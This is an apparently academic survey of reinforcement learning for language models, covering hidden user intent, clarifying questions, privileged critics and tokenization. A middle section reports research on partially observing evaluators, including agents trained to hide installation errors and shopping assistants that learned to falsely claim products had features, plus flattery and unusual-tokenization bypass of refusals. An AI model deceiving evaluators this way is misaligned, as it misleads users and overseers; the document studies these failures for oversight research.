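Corrections can also be applied to both tokens and whole responses. The VeXact paper trains Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and compares several corrections with a run that had no mismatch, whose training reward stayed near 0.93. When GRPO's ratios were computed with the sampler's own probabilities, the reward still fell to about 0.4. The updates still used the training software's gradients, which did not always have the intended effect on the sampler. In a separate check, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved against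 the sign of their advantage, while with VeXact none did. The correction that came closest to the mismatch-free run capped the ratios of individual tokens and rejected whole responses whose accumulated mismatch was too large.

Jin and colleagues use a similar design for mixture-of-experts models, capping token ratios and dropping the roughly 8 percent of responses in which the experts used by the sampling and training software differed most. In asynchronous training with Qwen3-30B-A3B, their method's best accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 averaged 65.4 percent, compared with 59.9 for the token cap alone and 60.9 for replaying the sampler's expert choices. On logic puzzles, dropping responses did not improve accuracy, which was 53.0 percent, compared with 53.7 for the token cap alone.

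## What the model cannot see: the user's intent and other hidden facts

Suppose someone types "How long is the flight to Portland?" The prefix contains the whole question, but it doesn't show whether the person means Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine, what they already know, or why they are asking. The score can depend on all of this, so the prefix may not be the complete state. Some researchers therefore describe text generation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker observes only part of the state.

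### The token-level POMDP

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, define a POMDP for language with eight parts:

(S, A, O, T, Z, μ_0, R, γ)

S, A, T, μ_0, R and γ are the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP. This model adds O, the set of observations, and Z, the probability of each observation in each state. The observation is the sequence of tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Han and Hu use the same actions in their MDP, but treat the token sequence as the state.

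Snell and colleagues do not specify what the state contains besides the tokens. Their algorithm learns token values from a fixed set of scored texts and handles the hidden part of the state by predicting each value from the entire token history. A critic in the ordinary MDP has the same input, so calling the problem a POMDP changes little in the algorithm.

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) use the same eight parts to describe learning from human feedback. They note that the discount factor is 1 and that the model takes no further action on a prompt after responding, "casting the problem as contextual bandits". Their description therefore combines a partly hidden state with a single action per prompt.

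*IntentRL* (2026) models an assistant that asks a user clarifying questions before a research task begins. The state is the user's complete intent, which stays fixed and hidden. The actions are the questions, and the user's answers become part of the observation, so each step can reveal something about the intent. Each guess in the word game Wordle, one of Snell and colleagues' tests, also brings clues about the hidden word, whereas a model writing a single response gets no such clues.

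### Why the hidden fact averages out

Let z be the hidden fact and p(z | x) its probability given the prompt. The complete state is then (s_t, z). The model draws each token from π(· | s_t), which does not depend on z, so its own tokens are not evidence about z. In Bayes' rule, the probability of the tokens written so far is the same for every z and cancels, which leaves

p(z | s_t) = p(z | x)

Writing "The flight to Portland, Oregon, takes" gives a model no new evidence that the user meant Oregon.

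The standard way to solve a POMDP is to add the decision-maker's belief about the hidden part to the state. Here the prompt determines the belief and nothing changes it later, so the prefix already contains everything needed. Define the average score of a response as

R̄(x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) R(x, y, z)

Because the response and the hidden fact are independent given the prompt,

E[ R(x, y, z) ] = E[ R̄(x, y) ]

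The ordinary MDP with R̄ as its final reward is therefore exact for the average score. Training the model doesn't require knowing p(z | x), because updates based on the actual scores R(x, y, z) have the same average as updates based on R̄, with the hidden fact adding only noise. The same is true when evaluators disagree, as with the people whose judgments of toxic comments Snell and colleagues use as a subjective, noisy reward.

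The argument requires the hidden facts to occur as often in training as they will in use. It also requires the model to write the text it is trained on, and a model that learns from a fixed dataset doesn't. Suppose the answers in the dataset were written by people who knew which Portland each user meant. Every answer would score 1, whether it was about Oregon or Maine, so a value function trained on this data would predict 1 for both openings. If 60 percent of users mean Oregon, the true values for a model that doesn't know which city the user means are 0.6 for Oregon and 0.4 for Maine. Imitation has a similar problem, because a model that copies these people will answer for Oregon 60 percent of the time and for Maine 40 percent. It will be right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 if it always answered for Oregon.

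### Two readings of one question

The single response with the highest average score may be worse than asking a question. Suppose the evaluator gives 1 to a direct answer about the right city, 0 to one about the wrong city, and 0.7 to a longer response that covers both, whichever city the user meant. A question such as "Which Portland do you mean?" scores 0 in a single-turn episode because it contains no answer. If a second turn counted, the question would lead to a right answer and score 0.9, after subtracting 0.1 for the user's trouble.

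| Response | User means Oregon (0.6) | User means Maine (0.4) | Average in one turn | Average if a second turn counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for Oregon | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer for Maine | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cover both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask which one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Single-turn training would teach the model to cover both cities, or to guess Oregon if covering both scored less than 0.6. The model would not learn to ask in either case. A question scores 0, so its advantage is 0 − V(x), which is negative whenever the model sometimes scores above 0. Training therefore makes questions less likely.

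M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for what a question is worth. With h for the conversation so far, o for the user's answer to question a, and U(y) for how useful the final response y is to the user:

worth of a = E_o[ max_y E[ U(y) | h, a, o ] ] − max_y E[ U(y) | h ]

The first term is the best expected result after hearing the answer, and the second is the best expected result without it. In the example they are 1 and 0.7, so the question is worth 0.3, or 0.2 after subtracting the user's trouble. A question is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead to the same response.

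The single-turn episode could represent this if the evaluator gave the question the score it would eventually lead to, here 0.9. M R and colleagues describe a similar earlier method, which simulates users with different readings of an ambiguous request and selects the clarifying question whose answers most help the model respond to them. So the single-turn model is inadequate because the episode ends before an observation that depends on the hidden fact can arrive, not because of the hidden fact alone.

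### Training models to ask

*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that language models often answer one plausible reading of an ambiguous request instead of asking what the user meant. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) suggests this may be because a clarifying question can't get credit for what its answer makes possible when each reply is labeled on its own. This fits the example, but there may be other causes, such as a shortage of clarifying questions in the text that models first learn from.

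Khebour and Krishnaswamy built a test in which a shopper refers to an object in a store and the assistant has to identify it from a list of candidates. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The assistant may ask up to three questions, each of which lowers the reward by 0.1. If one question would be enough to identify the object, asking it leads to a reward of 0.9, while answering immediately with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. In that case, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 95 percent sure. But always asking would be wasteful, because 1,701 of the 2,483 test episodes need no question.

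The BACE method uses a fixed language model to write one possible question and one possible answer at each turn, and trains only a small network that chooses between them. The network's input is a list of the candidates that the shopper's replies have not ruled out. This list is a belief about the hidden fact, and unlike the belief in a single response, it changes as replies arrive. BACE picked the best number of questions more consistently than GRPO did.

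M R and colleagues tested how many details missing from a request a model can recover by asking questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and then had to write its own description. Its reward in training was the share of the missing details that appeared in the final text. As in GRPO, every token in a conversation, including those in the questions, got the same advantage. The table gives the percentage of missing details recovered on 78 test images. "Patient" users answered every question, while "impatient" users could stop early.

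| Assistant | No questions | One question per missing detail, patient user |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6 | 78.2 |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2 | 76.4 |

Without asking questions, every version of the assistant recovered less than a fifth of the missing details. Training barely changed that figure but nearly tripled recovery when the assistant could ask, so the assistant had mainly learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. When the two trained assistants could choose when to stop asking, they asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Both had trained with a fixed number of questions, so they had never practiced making that choice.

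The skill carried over to people. In a study, 76 participants each tried to reproduce pictures with an assistant's help. Those using the assistant trained with patient users answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, and finished sooner. The questions and answers were longer, but the images improved more. However, the participants could look at the target picture the whole time, whereas someone planning a vacation may not know what they want until they see some options.

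### One prompt, many users

Averaging also conceals differences between users. Suppose one response scores 0.6 for everyone, and another scores 1 for 60 percent of users and 0 for the rest. Both have the same R̄, so training treats them as equally good. If the hidden fact is a preference rather than a city, the second response satisfies the majority at the expense of a minority, and it may always be the same minority. A developer who cares about the worst-served group needs a different objective, such as the lowest average score over all values of z. In the Portland example, this objective favors covering both cities, even if that scores only 0.55 and guessing Oregon averages 0.6. The developer would also need to know z for at least some of the training data, which averaging doesn't require.

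Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, object that reinforcement learning requires a fixed reward for each state and action, whereas people's preferences keep changing. Averaging answers part of this objection, because R̄ has a single value for each prompt and response even if every user would give a different score.

But R̄ is only correct for the mix of users in the training data. If the share of users who mean Oregon rises from 60 to 80 percent, guessing Oregon becomes better than covering both, but a model trained on the earlier users will still do the latter. Adding information about the user to the prompt helps with both problems, because p(z | x) then depends on who is asking.

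### When the user's intent changes

In a real conversation, users add details, correct themselves and move on to new tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the hidden state is the user's current intent and the language model sees only the conversation. This intent consists of a task, such as finding a restaurant, and a set of conditions, such as a city and a type of food.

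To measure how well models keep up, they turned ordinary test problems into conversations. Each conversation ends at the original problem, so the original checker can grade the final answer. They built the earlier turns by working backward from that problem. In some turns the user reveals a new condition, in others corrects a wrong one, and in others switches from a related task to the next. The main test includes each kind of change twice, for six changes in seven turns. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original problem and at the end of the conversation, for four of the nine models.

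| Model | GSM8K (math) | BIRD-SQL (database queries) | BrowseComp+ (search) | SWE-Bench Verified (software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

The math results are the most reliable, with 200 problems and similar drops for every model. The software test has only 50 problems, so GPT 5.5's six-point drop is a difference of three problems. Three other models fell to 0, but at least one of them, GPT 5.1, kept running out of its 100 tool calls per turn, so its score may reflect that limit more than a misunderstanding of the user. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 200 calls per turn, so the models are hard to compare on this test.

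Conversation length does not explain the drop. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0 percent on four-turn math conversations with three changes. Repeating earlier turns to bring the total to seven left the score nearly unchanged at 87.5 percent, while seven turns with six changes lowered it to 82.0 percent. Task switches lowered math scores the most. With two changes of a single kind, GPT 5.5 scored 87.5 percent after switches, compared with 96.0 percent after new conditions and 97.0 percent after corrections.

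### Missing information and missing computation

By the last turn of these conversations, the user has stated every condition of the final task. The final response is then an ordinary single-turn episode whose prompt x is the whole conversation, and p(z | x) should be close to 1 for the right intent. Some turns are terse enough to leave a little doubt about which earlier conditions still apply, but the conversation contains most of what the model needs, so the errors come mainly from failing to work out what it implies.

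Two further tests support this. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent after each turn of the math conversations. A judge rated its statements 96 percent correct after two corrections but only 82 percent after two task switches. Tack and colleagues also restated the complete current intent for GPT 5.5 at every turn of the database conversations. The model could have inferred almost everything in the restatement, yet accuracy in conversations with task switches rose from 65 to 75 percent. That was still below the 80 percent for the original problems, so material left over from earlier turns seems to interfere even when the model is told the intent.

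Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve this skill. Tack and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on math conversations for fewer than 50 steps, scoring only the final answer. Accuracy on conversations with changing intent rose from 64 to 76 percent, and accuracy on the original problems rose from 94 to 95 percent.

The Portland question is different because the model cannot work out which city the user means, however long it reasons. Missing information calls for a question, a better prompt or a hedged response. If the model has the information but has not done the computation needed to use it, the remedy is more training, more reasoning or a clearer presentation of that information. The POMDP describes missing information, but missing computation can occur even when the prefix is a perfect state.

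### Critics that see more than the model

A critic exists only during training, so it can use facts that the model will not have later. Let c be the extra information. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, give a sufficient condition for leaving the average update unchanged, which is that c must be independent of the next token y_t given the prefix s_t. The critic's value is then a baseline B(s_t, c) that doesn't depend on the token, and

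E[ B(s_t, c) ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) | s_t ] = 0

for the same reason as before. A fixed reference answer meets this condition, and so do the other responses to the prompt, together with their scores. The later tokens of the response itself, its actual score and the checker's comments on it do not, because they may depend on y_t.

The Portland example shows how a critic can benefit from access to the hidden fact, z. Suppose the model answers for Oregon with probability 0.8 and for Maine with probability 0.2. Without z, the critic uses the baseline 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. With z, it uses 0.8 if the user means Oregon and 0.2 if the user means Maine. The table shows the credit for answering "Oregon".

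| Critic | User means Oregon | User means Maine | Average credit | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know z | +0.44 | −0.56 | +0.04 | 0.24 |
| Knows z | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.04 | 0.038 |

The average credit is the same, so the model still learns the best response for someone who doesn't know z, but with much less noise. The technique comes from robotics, where a simulator can give the critic facts that the robot's sensors miss. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic doesn't need the full state, because any signal that depends on the state keeps the update unbiased. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat full access.

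Another way to use hidden information is to give it to a teacher, a copy of the model whose token probabilities the model then learns to match. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that this changes the objective, because the teacher may favor reasoning that the model can't reproduce without the same information. The imitator that answers correctly 52 percent of the time is an example. One advantage of a teacher is that it can use feedback on the finished response, which a critic can't do without biasing the update.

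### Extra context that adds no information

If the prompt determines the right answer, as in most math problems, the reference answer adds no information in principle:

E[ R | s_t, answer ] = E[ R | s_t ]

Extra context can still help a real critic, as it did in Qi and colleagues' small math test. Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea more widely with Qwen3-4B, comparing GRPO's group average, an ordinary critic and a "privileged" critic that saw extra context. Both critics used λ = 1, so they could affect training only by reducing noise.

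| Task | Extra context for the critic | Responses per prompt | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (generated puzzles) | Reference answer | 1 | Privileged critic above the ordinary one, which leveled off earlier |
| Reasoning Gym | Reference answer | 8 | Privileged critic slightly above the ordinary one, both above the group average |
| CodeIO (predicting a program's input or output) | The other three responses and their scores | 4 | Privileged critic above the group average, ordinary critic slightly below it |
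| Sudoku, one cell per turn | The solved grid | 4 | Privileged critic best, by the largest margin over the ordinary one |

Training with the privileged critic gave the highest reward in every setting. The privileged critic also explained more of the variation in scores than the ordinary critic. This difference was largest on Sudoku and smallest where the gain in reward was smallest. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, while a critic that sees the solution only has to compare the grid with it.

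The comparison between the two critics is fair because they used the same computation and settings. The comparison with the group average is less fair because each critic needed two additional machines. The results come from two or three runs per method with a 4-billion-parameter model. They are rewards during training, so they don't show how the models would do on new problems.

Venkatraman and colleagues also observe that the leave-one-out average is itself a simple privileged critic whose only input is the other responses' scores. Their second method, TETHER, mixes this average with an ordinary critic's prediction. It starts with the average alone and gives the critic more weight as the critic's predictions improve. It sets the weight using earlier batches so that a response's own score can't influence its baseline. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested but did worse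 than the group average on Sudoku.

*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of extra context. The critic usually sees two other responses to the same math problem, one right and one wrong, each labeled with its result. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five math competitions after training with PPO.

| What the critic sees besides the prefix | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
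|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary PPO) | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| The reference answer | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Two responses with the same result | 43.6 | 48.6 |
| A right and a wrong response, without labels | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| A right and a wrong response, with labels | 50.3 | 51.6 |

Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to added information. They split a critic's squared error into the uncertainty that remains given its inputs and the critic's own prediction error, and argue that extra context can reduce the first part. But for a fixed policy and an automatic checker, the other responses are independent of how the current one will end, so they cannot reduce the remaining uncertainty. The improvement must come from a lower prediction error. This would also explain why removing the labels erased most of the gain. A perfect critic could check the answers without labels, but a real one benefits from labels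 that show which attempt failed.

Other responses can inform the critic in two situations that this analysis leaves out. First, the policy keeps changing during training, and recent attempts indicate how capable the current version is. Second, the responses in a group may share a hidden fact. If the evaluator has a specific user in mind and gives a score of 0 to another response, which was about Oregon, the critic can infer that this user meant Maine.

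## What the evaluator cannot see

In the Portland example, the evaluator knew which city the user meant and the model did not. An evaluator can also lack information that the model has. Someone who rates an answer about a product may never have seen the product, so the score R(x, y) measures how good the answer looks to that person. The mapping to an MDP takes the score as given, and training optimizes the model for that score whether it is accurate or misleading.

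### Optimizing how an episode looks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who compare episodes they have only partly observed. An observation function O turns a complete episode ξ into what the evaluator sees, such as a log file. The evaluator then forms a belief b(ξ′ | O(ξ)), which gives a probability to each episode ξ′ that might have produced the log. With G(ξ) for the true total reward, the episode looks to the evaluator as if it were worth

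G_obs(ξ) = Σ_ξ′ b(ξ′ | O(ξ)) G(ξ′)

The evaluator tends to prefer the episode with the higher G_obs. A developer who assumes the evaluator saw everything will therefore mistake G_obs for the true reward. With enough comparisons, training maximizes J_obs(π) = E_π[ G_obs(ξ) ] instead of J(π) = E_π[ G(ξ) ].

The two objectives would agree if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because correct conditional expectations average to the true expectation. But the evaluator would have to update its belief about the policy whenever training changed the policy. If that belief stays fixed, a policy can score higher by producing logs that make it look good more often than the evaluator expects.

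### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can err in two directions. The overestimation error of an episode is E⁺(ξ) = max(0, G_obs(ξ) − G(ξ)), and the underestimation error is E⁻(ξ) = max(0, G(ξ) − G_obs(ξ)). Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages under a policy. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher than under the reference policy. The policy looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
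- Overjustification: Ē⁻ and J are both lower than under the reference policy. The evaluator underrates the policy less, but the true reward has fallen.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it. The advisor is better informed as a result, but the student is worse off because they have no time left to plan the next steps.

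Their main theorem assumes that an episode always produces the same observation. Let π* be a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and let π_obs be one that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. This follows from an identity:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. This difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so either Ē⁺ must rise, in which case π_obs shows deceptive inflation, or Ē⁻ must fall, in which case it shows overjustification.

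### An installation that may fail

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. A success adds 10 to the reward and a failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation, but a failure then subtracts 6, because the user dislikes hidden failures. The evaluator sees only the log. A success appears in the log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, but a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

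Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.5. The evaluator then values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises its apparent value by two points, although it lowers the true value by one. The table gives the values of the three plans in this case, and in another where the installation rarely works and the evaluator is more suspicious.

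| Plan after the drivers | True value J (success 0.5, suspicion 0.5) | Apparent value J_obs | True value J (success 0.1, suspicion 0.9) | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the best plan is to install CUDA and log any errors, but training selects a plan that hides them. The average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, so this is deceptive inflation. The deceptive inflation continues until the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6.

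In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping looks like a hidden failure to the evaluator, so training leads the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to leave any errors visible. The underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0, but the true value also falls, from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. Changing how strongly the evaluator suspects hidden errors would not fix this. Whenever stopping is the best plan and the installation has any chance of success, hiding errors looks better than stopping because it produces the ambiguous log less often.

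Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices in this small environment. When the success rate was one half, the resulting policies switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the formula predicts.

### What knowing the evaluator's beliefs can recover

A developer who knew the belief b could account for it when learning the reward. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons would then determine G up to a constant and the addition of some function G′ from a set they call the ambiguity. A function belongs to this set if some assignment of rewards to states can produce it and its expected value under the evaluator's belief is zero for every observation. Adding such a G′ to G doesn't change any of the evaluator's choices.

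The CUDA example has this problem, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two possibilities equally likely. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but rewards of 30 for success with errors suppressed and −10 for ordinary success also average 10. Even a developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly could therefore learn a reward that favors suppressing errors. In the experiment with success and suspicion both at 0.5, the method that accounted for the beliefs did lead the agent to hide errors.

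It found the best policy in the three other cases tested. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, since the ambiguity remained. The other two came from a similar example in which the evaluator can't tell a quiet, successful installation of NumPy from no attempt. The ambiguity disappears there because other episodes reveal enough about the states involved to calculate the total reward for making no attempt, and the reward for the quiet success then follows from the average. In such cases, the beliefs needn't be known exactly, because small errors in them cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

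### When the evaluator reads every word

An evaluator of a single response usually sees all of it, but not the facts, sources or work behind it. Let z stand for those hidden facts, and let b(z | x, y) be what the evaluator believes about them after reading the response. The apparent score is

R_obs(x, y) = Σ_z b(z | x, y) R(x, y, z)

This resembles the average score R̄ from the previous section, except that the probability of z now depends on y, because the response influences a reader who trusts it. The prefix is still a complete state for predicting R_obs, so the MDP models the apparent score exactly. But the reward is wrong, and adding information to the state would not correct it.

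Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state, which excludes the case where an agent tells the evaluator how things went. In text generation the response is part of the state, so their theorem still applies, with (x, y, z) as the episode and the text as the observation. But correcting for the evaluator's known beliefs becomes harder. The correction worked in the NumPy example because different episodes passed through the same states. Different complete responses end in different states, and each response can have any score. Without further assumptions, ratings of a response aren't enough to determine both how good it would be if its claims were true and how good it would be if they were false.

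In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an episode by features, such as the correctness and clarity of a proof, and assume that the episode's value is a weighted sum of them. The evaluator applies the right weights to the features the proof seems to have. This model also covers an evaluator who has the whole proof but can't follow it.

Suppose the evaluator believes that every clear proof is correct and every unclear one is wrong. We then can't infer from its ratings how much weight it gives to clarity and how much to correctness, because it believes the two always occur together. But if the evaluator can judge short proofs accurately, its ratings of a clear, correct one and a clear, wrong one are enough to determine both weights. Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine the weights in general if the true features of every possible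 episode are linear combinations of the features that the evaluator believes some observations to have.

The weights can then be applied to long proofs, but only if there is a way to tell which long proofs are correct. The theorem assumes that the true features are known, and finding them is often the hardest part. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of a large model might supply usable features, but they don't test this.

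### Experiments with a simulated shop

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features. The customers, simulated by another language model, could not see the table and had to rely on the assistant. A purchase that met the customer's requirement was worth up to 1, depending on the price, an unsuitable purchase was worth −1, and buying nothing 0. A customer who believes with probability q that a product is suitable therefore expects at most 2q − 1 from buying it. At the best price, a false claim looks better to the customer than an honest "none of these will do" whenever q is above 0.5.

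When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction with Llama-2-7B rose during training, while the true value of their decisions fell below zero. In one example, the trained assistant said that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the conversation, satisfaction and true value both rose, and the assistant said that no product had 8K. This method also improved both measures in a separate study with human participants.

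The outcome comes from a world model that does not take the assistant's answer as input. The answer still affects what the customer buys, but it no longer affects the evaluator's estimate of the product. This makes the probability of z independent of y again, as in the averaging argument. An inaccurate world model would still give wrong scores, but the assistant could not raise them by being persuasive.

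*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the claims themselves, using models from the same project. The experiment varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B said the cheapest product had that feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training on satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
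| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common. The share of positive claims that were about products the assistant knew to have the feature fell from 73 percent before training to 39 percent afterward, so an ideal evaluator would have come to trust the claims less. The models' answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that the drop came more from no longer reporting the facts than from losing track of them.

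This is strong evidence that deceptive inflation can occur when the evaluator reads every word, but it comes only from small models trained directly on the satisfaction of simulated customers. The two papers share models, so their results aren't independent. Neither tests overjustification, which in a written response might mean pages of citations and checks that the user didn't need.

### A reader whose inner state changes

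So far the evaluator's beliefs have been a fixed function of the text. A reader may also become amused, bored or annoyed while reading, and may then react differently to the same sentence. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti et al., 2024) adds this inner state to the MDP. At each token, the reader's state u_t depends on the text so far, the reader's earlier states and chance. The reward r(s_t, u_t, y_t) depends on the prefix s_t, the reader's state u_t and the token y_t. The reader may give feedback at several points, such as a thumbs-up whose probability increases with the reward, or only at the end.

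Like the user's intent, the inner state is hidden from the model but can be averaged out:

r̄(s_t, y_t) = E[ r(s_t, u_t, y_t) | s_t, y_t ]

Kausik and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses its actions from the visible history has the same expected total reward under r̄ as under r. Suppose an opening joke amuses 70 percent of readers and annoys the rest, and the finished response scores 1 with amused readers and 0.2 with annoyed ones. Its expected score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The joke is in the prefix, so the prefix is enough to predict this expected score.

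A state that contained only the latest sentence would not be enough to choose the best action. Kausik and colleagues construct a problem in which the right action depends on whether a certain state has already appeared. A policy that uses the history always receives a reward of 1, while one that uses only the current state and the time receives at most 0.75.

The averaging also requires that the model gets no reactions while it writes, since those would be evidence about u_t that is not in the prefix. The reader must also be in the same condition, on average, for each response. Someone who rates a hundred responses in a row gets tired, so a response's expected score depends on its place in the queue. Adding that place to the state may be enough if tiredness depends only on the number of responses. If it depends on the content of earlier responses, the episodes are no longer independent.

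Even when the prefix is a complete state, the reader's satisfaction may be the wrong goal. If flattery leads readers to give higher scores, r̄ includes those scores and training will favor flattery. Kausik and colleagues take satisfaction as the objective, so their model has nothing that corresponds to the gap between J and J_obs.

### What the learning guarantees require

Kausik and colleagues also prove how quickly an algorithm can learn in their model. They assume that the true rewards are bounded, that the rewards and transitions each belong to a known class of functions, and that the text fully determines the reader's inner state.

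The last assumption matters because feedback may not be proportional to reward. Suppose a reader gives a thumbs-up with probability σ(r). One response always has a reward of 1 and gets a thumbs-up 73 percent of the time. Another has a reward of 6 or −2 with equal probability, depending on the reader's mood. Its average reward is 2, but it gets a thumbs-up only 56 percent of the time. Counting thumbs-ups would favor the first response despite its lower average reward.

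Under these assumptions, the total reward lost while learning grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. The bound has one part for learning the transitions and another for learning the rewards. Treating the whole history as the state would make the first part grow exponentially with episode length. The algorithms of Kausik and colleagues avoid this growth, but that matters little for a language model, whose transitions are already known.

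The reward part can still be very large. Kausik and colleagues use the example of a combination lock with H digits and A options per digit, which has A^H possible combinations. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, an algorithm can find the digits one at a time. If feedback comes only at the end, the loss of any algorithm grows at least as fast as √(A^H × N) over N episodes. With six digits and ten options, A^H is a million. A reader whose final score depends on such an exact sequence of reactions would be very hard to learn from, even though the prefix is a complete state. Feedback on individual passages could make the task much easier.

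## Text as the state instead of token numbers

The state in the token-level MDP is a sequence of token numbers, which contains more information than the text a reader sees. In the vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too, so a model can write the word either way. Neither a reader nor a checker that reads the text can tell the difference. The text could therefore be a simpler state, provided the choice of tokens doesn't affect what comes next.

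Most language models use byte-pair encoding. The encoder splits a text into characters and then joins neighboring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. This gives exactly one token sequence for each text, which is called its canonical tokenization. The smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary, so other token sequences decode to the same text. For example, if the vocabulary contains a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, the word "cab" has four tokenizations: cab, ca|b, c|ab and c|a|b (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023, *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*). The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. The abstract of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can be tokenized in more than 10^267 ways with the vocabulary of Llama 2.

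### When the text is a complete state

If the evaluator reads only the decoded text, text(y), two responses with the same text get the same score. A reward model that receives the sampled token numbers directly may score them differently. The language model also takes token numbers as input, so its next-token probabilities can differ after the single token "The" and after the two tokens "T" and "he". *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) cites earlier findings that models mostly handle unusual tokenizations well, but can answer an unsafe request in an unusual tokenization when they refuse the same request in the canonical one.

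Suppose a model opens with "The" 90 percent of the time and with "T", "he" the other 10 percent, and the chance of a right answer is 0.8 after the first and 0.5 after the second. These numbers exaggerate the difference to make it visible. The best single value for the text "The" is then the average:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the model started using both tokenizations equally often, this value would fall to 0.65, although neither prefix had become worse. So the value of a text depends on how often the model reaches it through each tokenization, as well as on what the model does afterward.

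Token boundaries also affect what the value of a text state means. A model that writes "The" as one token never passes through the state "Th". The value of "Th" could mean the average score of all responses that begin with those letters, or of only those in which a token ends right after "Th", and the two averages can differ.

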